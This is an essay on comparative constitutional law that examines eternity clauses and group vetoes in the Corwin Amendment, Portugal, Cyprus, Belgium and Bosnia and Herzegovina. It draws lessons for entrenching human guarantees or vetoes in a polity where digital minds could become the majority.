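The Corwin Amendment had the same weakness as the equal suffrage clause, because a ban on amendments hardly restrains people who can repeal the ban first. Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, thinks this gives commentators some justification for reading the equal suffrage clause as also protecting itself from repeal. A court sympathetic to slaveholders could have read the Corwin Amendment the same way.

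Several senators thought the ban would never bind anyone. Thomas Clingman of North Carolina called it a "mere nullity", and Benjamin Wade of Ohio argued that one convention cannot bind the next. Mason went further and argued that the power that makes a constitution can unmake any part of it, including the equal suffrage clause. Bryant replies that this argument would also undermine the amendment procedure in Article V, because if the founders of 1787 had no more authority than later amenders, they could not have bound anyone to that procedure.

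In Bryant's view, the founders had greater authority than the Congress of 1861 because they acted outside the existing law. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, required every state to agree to a change, but the founders put their new constitution into force with the consent of nine and appealed to the people's right to replace a government. The Congress of 1861 relied on Article V, so it had only the power that Article V gave it, and Bryant finds no sign that this included a power to stop later generations from using the same procedure. The judges who annulled Bangladesh's Article 7B reasoned similarly, but Bryant's argument would leave the Corwin Amendment in force until a later amendment repealed it.

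### An amending rule that amends itself

The disagreement between Douglas and his critics is an example of a puzzle that Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, takes from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross. Suppose an amendment is valid if, and only if, three quarters of the states ratify it, and three quarters of them then ratify a new rule that requires four fifths. The new rule is valid only because of the old one, yet it contradicts the old rule that three quarters is enough. In logic, a conclusion can't contradict a premise it depends on, so Ross doubted that an amending rule could authorise its own replacement.

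If Ross is right, the Corwin Amendment was invalid from the start, because it used Article V to change what Article V allows. But Suber counts 47 American states that have amended the amending rules in their own constitutions, and nobody has challenged them on the ground Ross gives. Suber concludes that a contradiction does not invalidate a legal change that passes the tests of legality people and officials accept.

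New Mexico came closest to testing the two-step repeal. Under one section of its 1911 constitution, only a convention may change the main rule on amendments. The attorney general, James Maloney, relied on this ban in 1969, then advised in 1970 that an ordinary amendment could repeal the section containing it. Suber calls this opinion the nearest thing to official American approval of such a repeal. No court ruled on the question, and attempts to repeal the section in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed.

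Legal theorists also distinguish two kinds of unlimited power. A body with continuing power can change any rule at any time, so it can never bind its successors, while a body with self-embracing power can permanently give up part of its power. Douglas assumed that Article V grants self-embracing power, and Wade assumed that it grants continuing power. Suber prefers continuing power because he considers it undemocratic for one generation to bind another irrevocably. But he admits that ignoring a ban the people have ratified is arguably just as undemocratic.

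The best legal answer seems to be that the Thirteenth Amendment would have been valid, especially if it had expressly repealed the Corwin Amendment. The Corwin Amendment did not forbid its own repeal, and under Bryant's argument the Thirteenth Amendment would have been valid even if it had. The Corwin Amendment could still have delayed abolition. The House approved the Thirteenth Amendment in January 1865 by 119 votes to 56, so it would have failed if three supporters had doubted its legality and voted against it. Senator James Simmons of Rhode Island had relied on a similar effect in the 1861 debate, when he predicted that states that had solemnly made such a promise would not break it.

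### How Portugal dropped a permanent commitment

Portugal's constitution of 1976 followed a left-wing revolution that had ended almost half a century of dictatorship. Its drafters made collective ownership of the main means of production and democratic economic planning unamendable. By the late 1980s Portugal had joined the European Economic Community, and its two largest parties no longer wanted a socialist economy. In 1989 they supplied the two-thirds majority in Parliament needed for an amendment, and changed the unamendable list itself. The list now protected the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership. The government could then sell companies that the revolution had nationalised, and the constitution otherwise stayed in force.

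Even if this was a fraud on the constitution, as Roznai holds, the result was arguably better than keeping an economic system that most voters had rejected, or scrapping a democratic constitution to end that system. The change was peaceful partly because the clause protected a policy. Workers in state companies could lose from privatisation, but they kept their votes and their other rights. American slaveholders stood to lose much of their wealth and their power over almost four million people, and they went to war even though Lincoln had said he did not intend to interfere with slavery in the states.

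Portugal's two-step method of repeal would work equally well against a minimum income for humans. A constitution can allow or forbid this method, but no voting procedure can allow the repeal of only unjust guarantees. Drafters who forbid two-step repeal to protect humans must accept that anyone the guarantee wrongs will be unable to use it either.

### A protected minimum and a protected power over others

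In *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment*, Albert (2013) warns against romanticising Article V, which Americans usually associate with free speech and wider voting rights. The same procedure almost made slavery permanent. Entrenchment protects whatever its drafters value, including grave wrongs. If it works, the victims may have no remedy except to break or replace the constitution.

The Corwin Amendment is an imperfect warning about unamendable clauses because it would have let each state abolish slavery within its borders, though only through legislatures that slaveholders often controlled. It also never took effect, so it isn't evidence that such a clause causes war.

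Judges can also entrench a wrong. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories. Amendments adopted after the Civil War reversed the decision. Albert (2017) sketches eight ways the Court could defend constitutional democracy by making its judgments immune from amendment. A Court with that power in the 1860s could have used it to protect *Dred Scott*.

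A good way to distinguish a guaranteed minimum for humans from the guarantee that slaveholders wanted is by what each requires of everyone else. Being an outnumbered minority doesn't distinguish the human case, because the white South saw itself as one too. A minimum income requires others to give up some resources, but they remain free to work, move and vote as they like. Slavery required particular people to obey, and owners benefited by controlling them. A minimum can also, in principle, belong to everybody on the same terms, even if copying digital minds made that expensive, while a power to own others cannot, because someone has to be owned.

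Enslaved people also had no part in the decision. Senator Edward Baker of Oregon hoped that slavery would end, but told the Senate that he loved the interests of his own race best. Human drafters might feel the same about their species, and would probably write their guarantee before any digital mind could vote. The objection that digital minds had no say would be much weaker if the drafters could defend the guarantee to them as equals than if it depended on ignoring them.

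A human entitlement could pass these tests when adopted and fail them later. Suppose a constitution permanently guaranteed humans their existing property, including data centres and the software running in them. If some of that software turned out to have moral status, the clause would protect the ownership of minds, even if nobody had intended this. The word "property" would obscure it, just as "domestic institutions" obscured slavery. Even a minimum income could become a protected power over others if the state funded it with the forced labour of digital minds and judges held that the funding was protected too.

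Drafters could reduce this danger by stating that no human entitlement includes a right to own a mind with moral status or force it to work. Someone would then have to decide which systems have that status, and the humans who profited from owning them would have a strong reason to deny it.

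## Cyprus and Belgium: separate majorities for each community

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice-president, wanted to protect the slave states by giving every major interest in the country a group veto, the power to block a decision however small the group. This protection was much broader than the Corwin Amendment, which Congress proposed eleven years after his death and which would have placed only one subject beyond amendment. Cyprus adopted group vetoes of this kind in 1960, but they stopped working within four years. Belgium adopted them in 1970 and still has them.

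### Calhoun and Lijphart on vetoes

Calhoun set out his theory in *A Disquisition on Government*, reprinted in the collection *Union and Liberty*. He assumed that people feel their own interests more strongly than other people's, so those who govern will abuse their power unless something stops them. Elections make rulers answer only to a majority of voters, and that majority can tax its opponents and spend the money on its supporters. Calhoun did not think a written constitution could prevent this, because the majority would choose the officials who interpret it, and those officials would read the government's powers broadly. Dividing power between branches would only slow the majority down, since in time it would control them all.

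Calhoun's remedy was the concurrent majority, a rule that a decision needs a separate majority within each of several groups. *John C. Calhoun* (Rice, 1991) quotes his demand that government take "the sense of each interest or portion of the community" and obtain the consent of each. In *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States*, Calhoun suggested two presidents, one for the slave states and one for the free states, who would both have to approve every act of Congress.

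The obvious objection to requiring separate majorities is that nothing would get done. Calhoun answered that people compromise when they have to, as jurors usually do when their verdict must be unanimous. He even expected vetoes to spread "kind feelings" between factions. But jurors have no stake in the verdict, and if they can't agree, a judge can retry the case with a new jury.

Calhoun used his theory of the concurrent majority to protect slavery, which he had called a positive good. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* notes that his political thought consistently defended the slaveholding states. Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850, and he proposed no veto for them. This shows that vetoes protect only the groups that are given them, and his theory has no fair way to choose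 those groups. It doesn't refute his claim that majorities exploit minorities.

The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart made a more democratic case for minority vetoes in the 1960s and 1970s. He studied countries such as the Netherlands and Belgium, where religious or language communities voted largely as blocs. If one bloc wins every election, the others never share in power. He therefore recommended governing coalitions of all the main groups, proportional shares of public posts, and self-government for each group in its own affairs. He added a mutual veto, which he traced to Calhoun, because a minority inside a coalition can still lose every vote.

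Lijphart thought deadlock would be rarer than critics feared. He argued that a group that overuses its veto invites others to use theirs, that groups that feel safe have less reason to block anything, and that leaders can see that paralysis hurts their own followers. His argument assumes that each group wants the shared state to work. Other scholars, notably Donald Horowitz, objected that such arrangements reward politicians for appealing only to their own community. Lijphart also thought power-sharing was poorly suited to a society that had one clear majority group, as Cyprus did.

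### The Cypriot constitution of 1960

When British rule of Cyprus ended in 1960, about 77% of the population was Greek Cypriot and 18% was Turkish Cypriot. Many Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots had wanted partition. The Greek and Turkish governments agreed on the outline of a constitution in Zurich in February 1959, with no Cypriots taking part. Eight days later, the leaders of both communities signed it in London, with no opportunity to change it.

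The *Constitution of the Republic of Cyprus*, as translated by the Office of the Law Commissioner (2025), provides for a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each elected by their own community. Much like Calhoun's two presidents, either can veto laws and cabinet decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Greek Cypriots elect 70% of the House of Representatives and Turkish Cypriots 30%, "independent of any statistical data", so a census cannot alter the shares. In the original fifty-seat House, that meant 35 Greek Cypriot seats and 15 Turkish Cypriot seats.

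Most laws need a simple majority of the House. Taxes, laws on municipalities and changes to the electoral law also need separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish Cypriot members who vote. If all fifty members voted, eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax that the other 42 supported.

Cyprus combined these vetoes with an eternity clause. Article 182 lists 48 Basic Articles, some only in part, that nobody may amend "in any way". They include the vetoes, the separate majorities and the shares of seats. Article 182 is itself on the list, which rules out both the two-step repeal that Portugal used and a change to the amendment procedure like El Salvador's. Two thirds of each community's representatives can together amend the rest of the constitution, but the communities had no lawful way to renegotiate the most important rules, even if every representative agreed.

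In the Treaty of Guarantee, Greece, Turkey and Britain recognised and guaranteed the state of affairs that the Basic Articles established, and promised to consult one another if anyone breached it. Each reserved the right to act alone if they could not act together, but only to restore that state of affairs.

The constitution also regulated who belonged to each community, which would matter if citizens could copy themselves. A Greek Cypriot could join the Turkish community only with the approval of its Communal Chamber, the elected body that ran its schools and religious affairs. But new citizens who belonged to neither community could choose one without approval. If digital minds had become citizens, enough of them could have joined the smaller community to control its veto.

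### Deadlock and the thirteen proposals

The tax veto caused trouble almost at once. The constitution let colonial tax laws continue only until the end of 1960, after which both communities had to agree on new ones. Turkish Cypriot members soon refused to renew the old laws until the government created the separate municipalities the constitution promised and filled 30% of civil service posts with Turkish Cypriots. This left the republic without an income tax law, and the communities had to rely on their Communal Chambers' power to tax their own members. The veto over taxes had become a way to demand action on other subjects, and it was especially powerful because no state can go long without taxes.

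The constitution required separate Greek and Turkish municipalities in the five largest towns. Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriot president, thought this unworkable. The two sides could not agree on boundaries, and the old municipal laws expired at the end of 1962. Each side then tried to run the towns under its own rules. In April 1963 the Supreme Constitutional Court, which had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a foreign president, annulled both attempts. The court's president resigned that summer, and the court stopped sitting.

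Cyprus also failed to form the army its constitution provided for. Antifon's *President Makarios 1963 proposals* (2010), a blog's copy of a document by Makarios, explains that the cabinet wanted every unit to be mixed. The vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, wanted separate units and vetoed the plan, which left the matter undecided. Meanwhile, both communities built up unofficial armed groups.

On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished the presidential vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the municipalities and the courts, and reduced the Turkish Cypriot share of public posts to match their share of the population. Some of these changes would have made government easier, but together they would have reduced the Turkish Cypriots from a partner with vetoes to an ordinary minority. Most of the amendments also contradicted Basic Articles, so no vote could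 lawfully have adopted those. Turkey rejected the proposals in mid-December, and fighting began on 21 December. The fighting killed several hundred people over the following months and drove thousands of Turkish Cypriots into armed enclaves.

Turkish Cypriot ministers, members of the House and officials stopped taking part in the government. *The Excuse of State Necessity And Its Implications on the Cyprus Conflict* (2004) puts both "withdrawal" and "ejection" in quotation marks because the two communities still disagree about which it was. Papastylianos, in *The Cypriot Doctrine of Necessity within the Context of Emergency Discourse*, traces the crisis to the main political actors' strategic use of the constitution since 1960. This seems fairer than blaming only the side that cast the vetoes, because Greek Cypriot leaders had also delayed carrying out provisions they disliked.

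### The *Ibrahim* decision

By June 1964 Cyprus's two highest courts had stopped working, because each needed a foreign president and neither had one. In July the House, without its Turkish Cypriot members, merged the two courts into a new Supreme Court and let judges try cases regardless of community. The vice-president did not sign the law, and the government published it only in Greek.

The challenge arose in a bail dispute. *The Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim and Others* (1964), in the Cyprus Law Reports, describes four young Turkish Cypriots caught in the Kyrenia mountains with loaded rifles. A district judge released them on bail, and the attorney-general appealed to the new court. Their lawyer argued that this court did not lawfully exist because the law creating it contradicted unamendable articles.

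All three judges upheld the law, though they accepted that it did not follow the constitution's text. They read an implied exception for necessity into the Cypriot constitution, so that the state could survive an emergency that its drafters had not provided for. One of them, Josephides, set four conditions:

- the necessity must be imperative and inevitable, or the circumstances exceptional;
- no other remedy may be available;
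- the measure must be proportionate to the necessity;
- it must last no longer than the exceptional circumstances.

Vassiliades blamed the drafters for writing a constitution that was "fixed and immovable" while people and circumstances changed. Triantafyllides reasoned that a constitution is supreme because it expresses the will of the people, who can express it again by amending the constitution. Cypriots had never adopted theirs, and even a unanimous vote of the House could not change its Basic Articles. He thought the constitution's origins made it a weaker limit on what the legislature could do in an emergency, though he did not say it was invalid.

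Vassiliades is only partly right. The ban on amendment did prevent a lawful compromise over the Basic Articles, but Turkish Cypriots rejected the thirteen proposals because of their content, and would presumably have done so even if the constitution had allowed amendment by agreement.

The judges had good reason to keep some court open, because otherwise nobody, Greek or Turkish Cypriot, could have appealed against a conviction. But the exception has lasted far longer than the crisis in the courts. Varnava (2015) describes the restructuring of 1964 to 1967 as the implementation of Makarios's thirteen points. Politis' *Doctrine of Necessity Still Underpins Cyprus State, 62 Years On* reports that the state still relies on necessity to function without Turkish Cypriots. The House passed nineteen constitutional amendments between 1989 and 2024, although the constitution requires two thirds of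 the Turkish Cypriot representatives to vote in favour. According to the preamble to one of them, on Legislationline, the article it changes is not a Basic Article. Legislators have therefore formally kept the list of unamendable rules, even though the minority can no longer exercise its power to consent.

Human representatives among digital minds would face the same danger if they boycotted a parliament or if the majority drove them out. The majority could say that government had to continue, and a court might agree.

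### Belgium's special majorities

About 60% of Belgians speak Dutch and live mostly in Flanders, in the north. Most of the rest speak French and live in Wallonia, in the south, or in Brussels. French speakers dominated the state for more than a century after independence in 1830, although they were the smaller group. By the 1960s Flanders had become the richer region, and French speakers feared that the Dutch-speaking majority would start to outvote them. Parliament amended the constitution in 1970 to prevent this.

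Members of Belgium's Parliament belong to a Dutch or a French language group. Article 4 of the constitution, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)* (2025), requires a special majority for certain laws. Most members of each group must be present, and the law needs a majority of the votes in each group and two thirds of all votes. Parliament needs this special majority to move the borders between language areas or change the powers of the regions. Pironnet's *Introduction to Belgian Law* (2022) reproduces the special laws on regional powers, the Constitutional Court and Brussels.

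Apart from the prime minister, the cabinet also has equal numbers of French and Dutch speakers. As Veny (2014) explains, a language group can only suspend other bills temporarily, through a procedure called the alarm bell. Three quarters of the group's members must sign a motion stating that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities. Parliament then stops work on the bill, and the cabinet has thirty days to give an opinion and may suggest changes. After that, Parliament can pass the bill by an ordinary majority, and the same group can't use the procedure against it again. The procedure does not apply to budgets.

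Language groups have used the alarm bell only twice in more than half a century, by the usual count. French speakers first used it in 1985 against a bill on higher education in the Flemish province of Limburg. Wasaweb's *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010) reports that they used it again on 29 April 2010 to stop Flemish parties from splitting Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district in which French-speaking parties could win votes in Flemish suburbs. The government had already fallen over the issue, and after the next election Belgium went 541 days without a full government. In 2012 the parties split the district as part of a larger bargain. French speakers in six suburbs kept the right to vote for candidates in Brussels, and the city received more money.

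The alarm bell's two uses in that time could mean that the threat alone makes governments negotiate. They could also mean that the procedure matters little, because a cabinet with equal numbers from each group seldom proposes a bill that would provoke either group.

### A gap in the Belgian amendment rule

Belgium requires less agreement between the communities for a constitutional amendment than for a special law. Parliament first names the articles it wants to change, which dissolves both houses and leads to an election. The new houses can then amend those articles if two thirds of their members are present and two thirds of the votes are in favour. Unlike a special law, an amendment doesn't need a majority in each language group.

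French speakers hold roughly 60 of the 150 seats in the lower house, more than a third, so they can block a constitutional amendment if 51 of them vote against it or stay away. If population changes reduced them to 45 seats, a special law would still need a majority of their votes, but the 105 Dutch speakers could amend the constitution alone and repeal that requirement. Digital minds could exploit a similar weakness by copying themselves until humans had too few seats to block an amendment. Cyprus had avoided this weakness by making both its vetoes and its amendment rule unamendable.

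Belgium has also loosened its amendment procedure once, to carry out the 2012 bargain. Parliament used the existing procedure to let the sitting houses amend a list of articles without another election. El Salvador also dropped its intervening election, but one party held nearly all the seats there, whereas in Belgium parties from both communities had agreed.

### Why one arrangement collapsed and the other lasted

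How much harm a veto does depends heavily on what happens if nobody gives way. The Cypriot vetoes covered decisions the state needed to function. When the communities disagreed about taxes, the old law expired and the treasury lost revenue. If Belgians fail to agree on a special law, the existing one stays in force. During the 541 days, regional governments kept running schools and much of the economy, and a caretaker cabinet handled urgent federal business.

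Belgium's mild veto also lets the majority act in the end. Cyprus had a mild veto too: the president or vice-president could send any law back to the House for a second vote. But absolute vetoes applied to the subjects that most divided the communities. The constitutional court was supposed to settle disputes about the rules, but it broke down along with the rest of the system.

Outside guarantors gave each Cypriot community an alternative to compromise. Turkish Cypriots could expect Turkey's protection, and Greek Cypriots who still hoped for union with Greece had little reason to make the republic succeed. In 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew Makarios, and Turkey invaded, citing the Treaty of Guarantee. The treaty allowed action only to restore the constitutional order, but Turkish troops stayed, and the island is still divided. In Belgium, by contrast,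 neither France nor the Netherlands has ever offered to defend one community against the other.

Belgians have stronger reasons to bargain than Cypriots had. Dutch speakers are a majority in the country but a minority in Brussels, where they have guaranteed seats in the regional parliament, so they and French speakers each need protection somewhere. Neither group could easily leave Belgium without losing Brussels. In Cyprus, Turkish Cypriots were the minority almost everywhere and lived scattered across the island, which made regional self-government difficult.

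Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. Belgians had shared a state for 140 years before they adopted their vetoes, while Cypriots received theirs from foreign governments soon after an armed conflict. Belgian parties also wrote their own rules and have revised them repeatedly. These histories may explain the different outcomes better than the details of either voting system do. Neither case settles whether ethnic vetoes discriminate. "Bosnia and Herzegovina: group vetoes against unamendable equal rights" covers how European judges have considered that complaint.

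### What happens when one group grows

Suppose a law needs a majority of humans and a majority of digital minds to pass. It would cost each of the 100 humans 3 units of income and give each digital mind 1 unit.

| Digital minds | Human votes needed | Total loss to humans | Total gain to digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 300 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 51 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 51 | 300 | 1,000,000 |

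Copying digital minds never changes the second column. Under a two-thirds rule without separate majorities, 200 digital minds could pass the law even if every human objected.

But the effect of blocking the law depends on the number of digital minds. With 100, the veto prevents a law that would do more harm than good. With 10,000, the digital minds could pay each human 4 units to consent and still keep 9,600, so everyone would be better off. A veto allows that deal, which an unamendable ban would rule out. The humans might still hold out for 90 units each, or for something unrelated, as Turkish Cypriots did over taxes. If the talks failed, the two groups together would lose 9,700 units of possible income, and the loss would grow with the digital population.

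Adding up gains and losses has its limits, because it could also justify taking the food that humans live on if the digital population were large enough. A veto is useful when a group stands to lose something that payment can't replace. But a veto over ordinary laws gives the majority a growing reason to look for a way around it, and the Greek Cypriot House found one when it had much less to gain than a digital majority would.

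## Bosnia and Herzegovina: group vetoes against unamendable equal rights

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina gives offices and vetoes to three ethnic groups, much as the Cypriot constitution gave them to two. But Bosnia's eternity clause protects human rights rather than the groups' power, and people who belong to none of the three groups have used those rights to challenge the arrangement in court.

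Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution is an annex to the Dayton peace agreement, which ended the war of 1992 to 1995. In *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights noted that the constitution was drafted without any procedure that could have given it democratic legitimacy, and that it had never been officially published in the country's languages.

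### Three peoples and their vetoes

The preamble names "Bosniacs, Croats, and Serbs, as constituent peoples (along with Others)", according to the official text in *Annex 4* from the Office of the High Representative (OHR), the international administrator. Bosniacs are mostly Muslim by tradition, Croats mostly Catholic and Serbs mostly Orthodox. The country has two self-governing Entities: the Federation, where most Bosniacs and Croats live, and Republika Srpska, where most Serbs live.

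Anyone may stand for the House of Representatives. The House of Peoples, which must also approve every law, has five Bosniacs and five Croats from the Federation and five Serbs from Republika Srpska. The Presidency has one Bosniac and one Croat from the Federation and one Serb from Republika Srpska. The population shares below are from the 2013 census, as reported in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025).

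| Group | Share of population | Seats in the House of Peoples | Seats in the Presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniacs | 50.0% | 5 | 1 |
| Serbs | 30.8% | 5 | 1 |
| Croats | 15.4% | 5 | 1 |
| Others | 3.7% | 0 | 0 |

Three of a people's five delegates can declare that a proposed decision is "destructive of a vital interest" of their people. The decision then needs a majority among each people's delegates. If most of another people's delegates object to this veto, a joint commission has five days to settle the dispute. If it fails, the Constitutional Court reviews whether the procedure was regular. Three delegates from the same people can also stop all business by staying away, because a quorum requires at least three from each people.

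The constitution does not define a vital interest. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in 2005 that the veto could block decisions, though others argued the risk was small because delegates had rarely used the veto. The commission worried most about bills that never came to a vote because politicians expected a veto. It wanted a definition limited mainly to subjects such as language, education and culture.

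### An eternity clause for human rights

Article X(2) of the *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* (1995, Legislationline) forbids any amendment that would "eliminate or diminish" the rights in Article II "or alter the present paragraph". The last phrase rules out the two-step repeal that Portugal used. Article II applies the European Convention on Human Rights directly, with "priority over all other law", and prohibits discrimination on grounds that include national origin. Despite guaranteeing equal rights regardless of ethnicity, the constitution reserves the state's highest offices by ethnicity.

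The mediators at Dayton knew this. The European Court, citing a history of the negotiations by the lawyer Gro Nystuen, reports that they accepted the reserved offices reluctantly because some of the warring parties insisted. The mediators added the clause on the Convention so that the country could phase out the offices later.

Article X(2) cannot do this by itself, because it restricts amendments and the reserved offices are part of the original text. As in Honduras, the same people adopted both conflicting provisions on the same day. Much depends on whether "all other law" includes the rest of the constitution. The Bosnian Constitutional Court held twice in early 2006 that the Convention does not outrank the constitution. That September it did consider a complaint from Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniac living in Republika Srpska who could not stand for the Presidency there, but found the restriction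 justified "at this moment".

Parliament could abolish the reserved offices by amendment, with two thirds of the votes in the House of Representatives and the approval of the House of Peoples, where each people can apparently use its veto. The offices are therefore amendable, but in practice a consent rule protects them, as one protects the American states' equal votes in the Senate. Article X(2) probably also prevents Parliament from adding new ethnic restrictions on who may stand for office. No court has had to decide this, because the only amendment so far, in 2009, concerned the district of Brčko.

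### The constituent peoples decision of 2000

The constitution of Republika Srpska called it the state of the Serb people and all its citizens, and the Federation's constitution named only Bosniacs and Croats as constituent peoples. In 1998 Alija Izetbegović, the Bosniac member of the Presidency, asked the Constitutional Court to annul these and other provisions. In July 2000 the Court ruled five to four that all three peoples are constituent throughout the country.

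The two Bosniac judges and the three foreign judges formed the majority, and all the Serb and Croat judges dissented. The majority treated the preamble of the state constitution as binding on the Entities. It reasoned that the country's division into two Entities did not entitle either to put one people above the others, and that doing so would help to preserve the results of ethnic cleansing despite refugees' right to return. Between 1991 and 2013, the Serb share of the population fell from 17.6% to 2.5% in what is now the Federation, and the Bosniac share fell from 28% to 14% in Republika Srpska.

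The decision made the three groups, rather than individual citizens, equal to one another. It extended group power to places where one of the groups had lacked it, and in 2002 the High Representative amended both Entities' constitutions to carry it out. In a passage that the Venice Commission later quoted, the Court saw no "total exclusion" of Others, the people outside the three groups, from standing for the Federation's legislature, partly because they had a place in its upper house. However, they have no place in the state's House of Peoples.

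### Sejdić and Finci

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, monitored Roma affairs for an international mission, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, was the country's ambassador to Switzerland. Neither would declare himself a Bosniac, Croat or Serb, so neither could stand for the House of Peoples or the Presidency.

In December 2009 the Grand Chamber, the European Court's panel for its most important cases, found discrimination in the rules for both bodies, by 14 votes to 3 for the House of Peoples and 16 to 1 for the Presidency. A state may treat people in similar situations differently only for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means, and the Court applies this test as strictly as possible when the difference is ethnic. The judges accepted that the drafters had wanted to restore peace and had needed the agreement of the three warring peoples. They said this could explain, "without necessarily justifying",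 the absence of Roma and Jewish representatives from the negotiations.

But they thought that by 2009 keeping the exclusion was disproportionate. The former enemies had merged their armies, and Parliament had just shown that it could amend the constitution. The Venice Commission had also described ways of sharing power that excluded nobody, such as limiting how many seats each people may hold. And Bosnia had promised reform when it joined the Council of Europe in 2002, and again in an agreement with the European Union in 2008.

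The judgment did not rule out vetoes. The Court agreed with the government that Bosnia did not have to adopt simple majority rule, and repeated that states may treat groups differently to correct "factual inequalities" between them. Humans could cite that exception if they needed protection that digital minds did not need.

Judge Ljiljana Mijović, joined by one colleague, dissented on the House of Peoples. She argued that nobody has a right to stand for it because it is a veto chamber appointed by the Entity legislatures. She also doubted that the country had become stable, since more than 1.2 million people had not returned to their pre-war homes. Judge Giovanni Bonello dissented on both bodies, writing that the three sides had agreed to "substitute dialogue for dynamite" only because of Dayton's exact ethnic balance.

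The dissenters were right that the majority said little about the risk of renewed conflict, but they did not show that peace depended on excluding Sejdić and Finci. Roma and Jews were not parties to the war, and Parliament could give them seats without taking away anyone's veto.

Later judgments applied the same reasoning to other people. Azra Zornić, who won in 2014, refused to name an ethnic group and described herself only as a citizen. Pilav won in 2016, ten years after losing in the domestic courts. He belonged to a constituent people but would have had to move to the Federation to stand for the Presidency.

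### Kovačević

Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist in Sarajevo, complained to the European Court as a voter. He could vote for a Bosniac or a Croat member of the Presidency but not for anyone else, and he had no influence on the choice of Serb delegates to the House of Peoples. He relied mainly on the right to vote for the candidate who best matched his politics, not on the right to stand for election (Strasbourg Observers 2025). In August 2023 a chamber of the Court ruled by six votes to one that he had suffered discrimination. The judgment went much further than the earlier ones because the rules restrict every voter's choice in some way.

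The government took the case to the Grand Chamber, which declared it inadmissible on 25 June 2025 and found that Kovačević had abused the right to apply to the Court. He had made unsupported accusations against the Court's president. He had also asked Sarajevo's city council to remove the word "Croat" from his online profile, then sent the Court a printout of the blank field to rebut the government's claim about his ethnicity.

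The judges also held that he was not a victim of discrimination. When they asked who had been treated more favourably than he had, he named voters in Republika Srpska but admitted that they could choose only Serbs. The Court replied that discrimination requires a difference in treatment. It said he was challenging the whole electoral system, which an individual cannot do without showing direct personal harm.

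The ruling replaced the chamber's judgment without deciding whether the electoral rules are lawful, and it did not overrule *Sejdić and Finci*. A critic in Verfassungsblog (2025) asked whether judges would still examine second chambers of parliament strictly. *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* replied on the same site that the critic had ignored the finding of abuse, which the judges reached by 16 votes to 1. That finding concerns only Kovačević's conduct, but the reasoning about victims would also apply to an honest applicant. People barred from office can still sue, while voters who want a wider choice of candidates will find it much harder. A digital mind excluded from a chamber of human representatives would be in much the same position as Sejdić.

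### Judgments that nobody has carried out

The European Court can declare a violation but cannot annul a constitution. The state must then change its own law under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's governments. In March 2025 the committee "deeply deplored" that Bosnia had still not made the required amendments. By then Bosnia had held four general elections under the rules the Court condemned in 2009, and another was due in October 2026. *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, an encyclopedia entry of March 2026, still lists only the Brčko amendment.

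Delegates of any one people can block reform in the House of Peoples, and the citizens who won their cases in Strasbourg have no delegates there. Outside pressure has not overcome this. The European Union made reform a priority in 2008, but Bosnia had still not carried it out by March 2024, when EU leaders agreed to open membership talks anyway.

This might encourage humans who hope to keep a veto after a court rules against it. But Bosnia's three peoples make up 96% of the population and have been able to ignore the other 4%. If humans held a veto in a mostly digital country, the excluded citizens would be the overwhelming majority and would probably be less patient.

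### The case for reserved power, and against it

The strongest argument for reserved power in Bosnia is that it helped end a war in which about 100,000 people died or disappeared. Croats are less than a sixth of the population and could lose every vote under majority rule. Mijović noted that in 2006 most voters still preferred nationalist parties because they felt safer with leaders from their own ethnic group. A group that has recently suffered massacres and expulsions has good reason to want more than a promise of equal treatment.

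These rules disadvantage about 130,000 people who belong to none of the three peoples. Justice Initiative's *Sejdic and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* counts 14 national minorities among those excluded. Bosnian law doesn't strictly rank people by descent, because they can declare their own ethnicity. A Roma politician could register as a Bosniac, but he would have to deny his own ethnicity to become eligible for an office that others can seek without doing so.

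Reserving offices for ethnic groups can also entrench ethnic divisions. The Venice Commission observed that electing each member of the Presidency for a separate ethnic seat encourages people to vote for their own group's fiercest advocate. It suggested in 2006 that there might be a legitimate reason to leave Others out of the House of Peoples if the chamber mainly exercised a veto over vital interests and no longer had full power over legislation.

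### Who belongs to the group

A group veto requires a legal definition of who belongs to the group, and an entrenched right to equality lets excluded people challenge that definition. Bosnia has no language or religion test for membership, and people can join a group without its approval. This spares them an official examination of their ancestry, but also makes it easier for outsiders to win offices reserved for a group.

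In the Federation, any voter may vote in either the Bosniac or the Croat contest for the Presidency. Bosniacs are 70.4% of the population there and Croats 22.4%. If turnout matched those shares, a third of the Bosniacs could outvote all the Croats and choose the Croat member, while the other two thirds filled the Bosniac seat. Croat nationalist parties say this is how Željko Komšić, for whom Kovačević worked, has repeatedly won the Croat seat. Bosnia could prevent this by testing people's descent or by requiring a group's approval, as Cyprus did for some changes of community. But stricter rules would give more people grounds to complain of discrimination.

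Humans could hardly rely on self-declaration, since any digital mind could declare itself human. Biology gives a clearer boundary than ethnicity, at least for now, but the Bosnian disputes suggest cases that biology might not settle.

| Dispute in Bosnia | Question for a veto held by humans |
|---|---|
| Sejdić and Finci belonged to no listed people | Who would represent a person whose brain is partly biological and partly hardware? |
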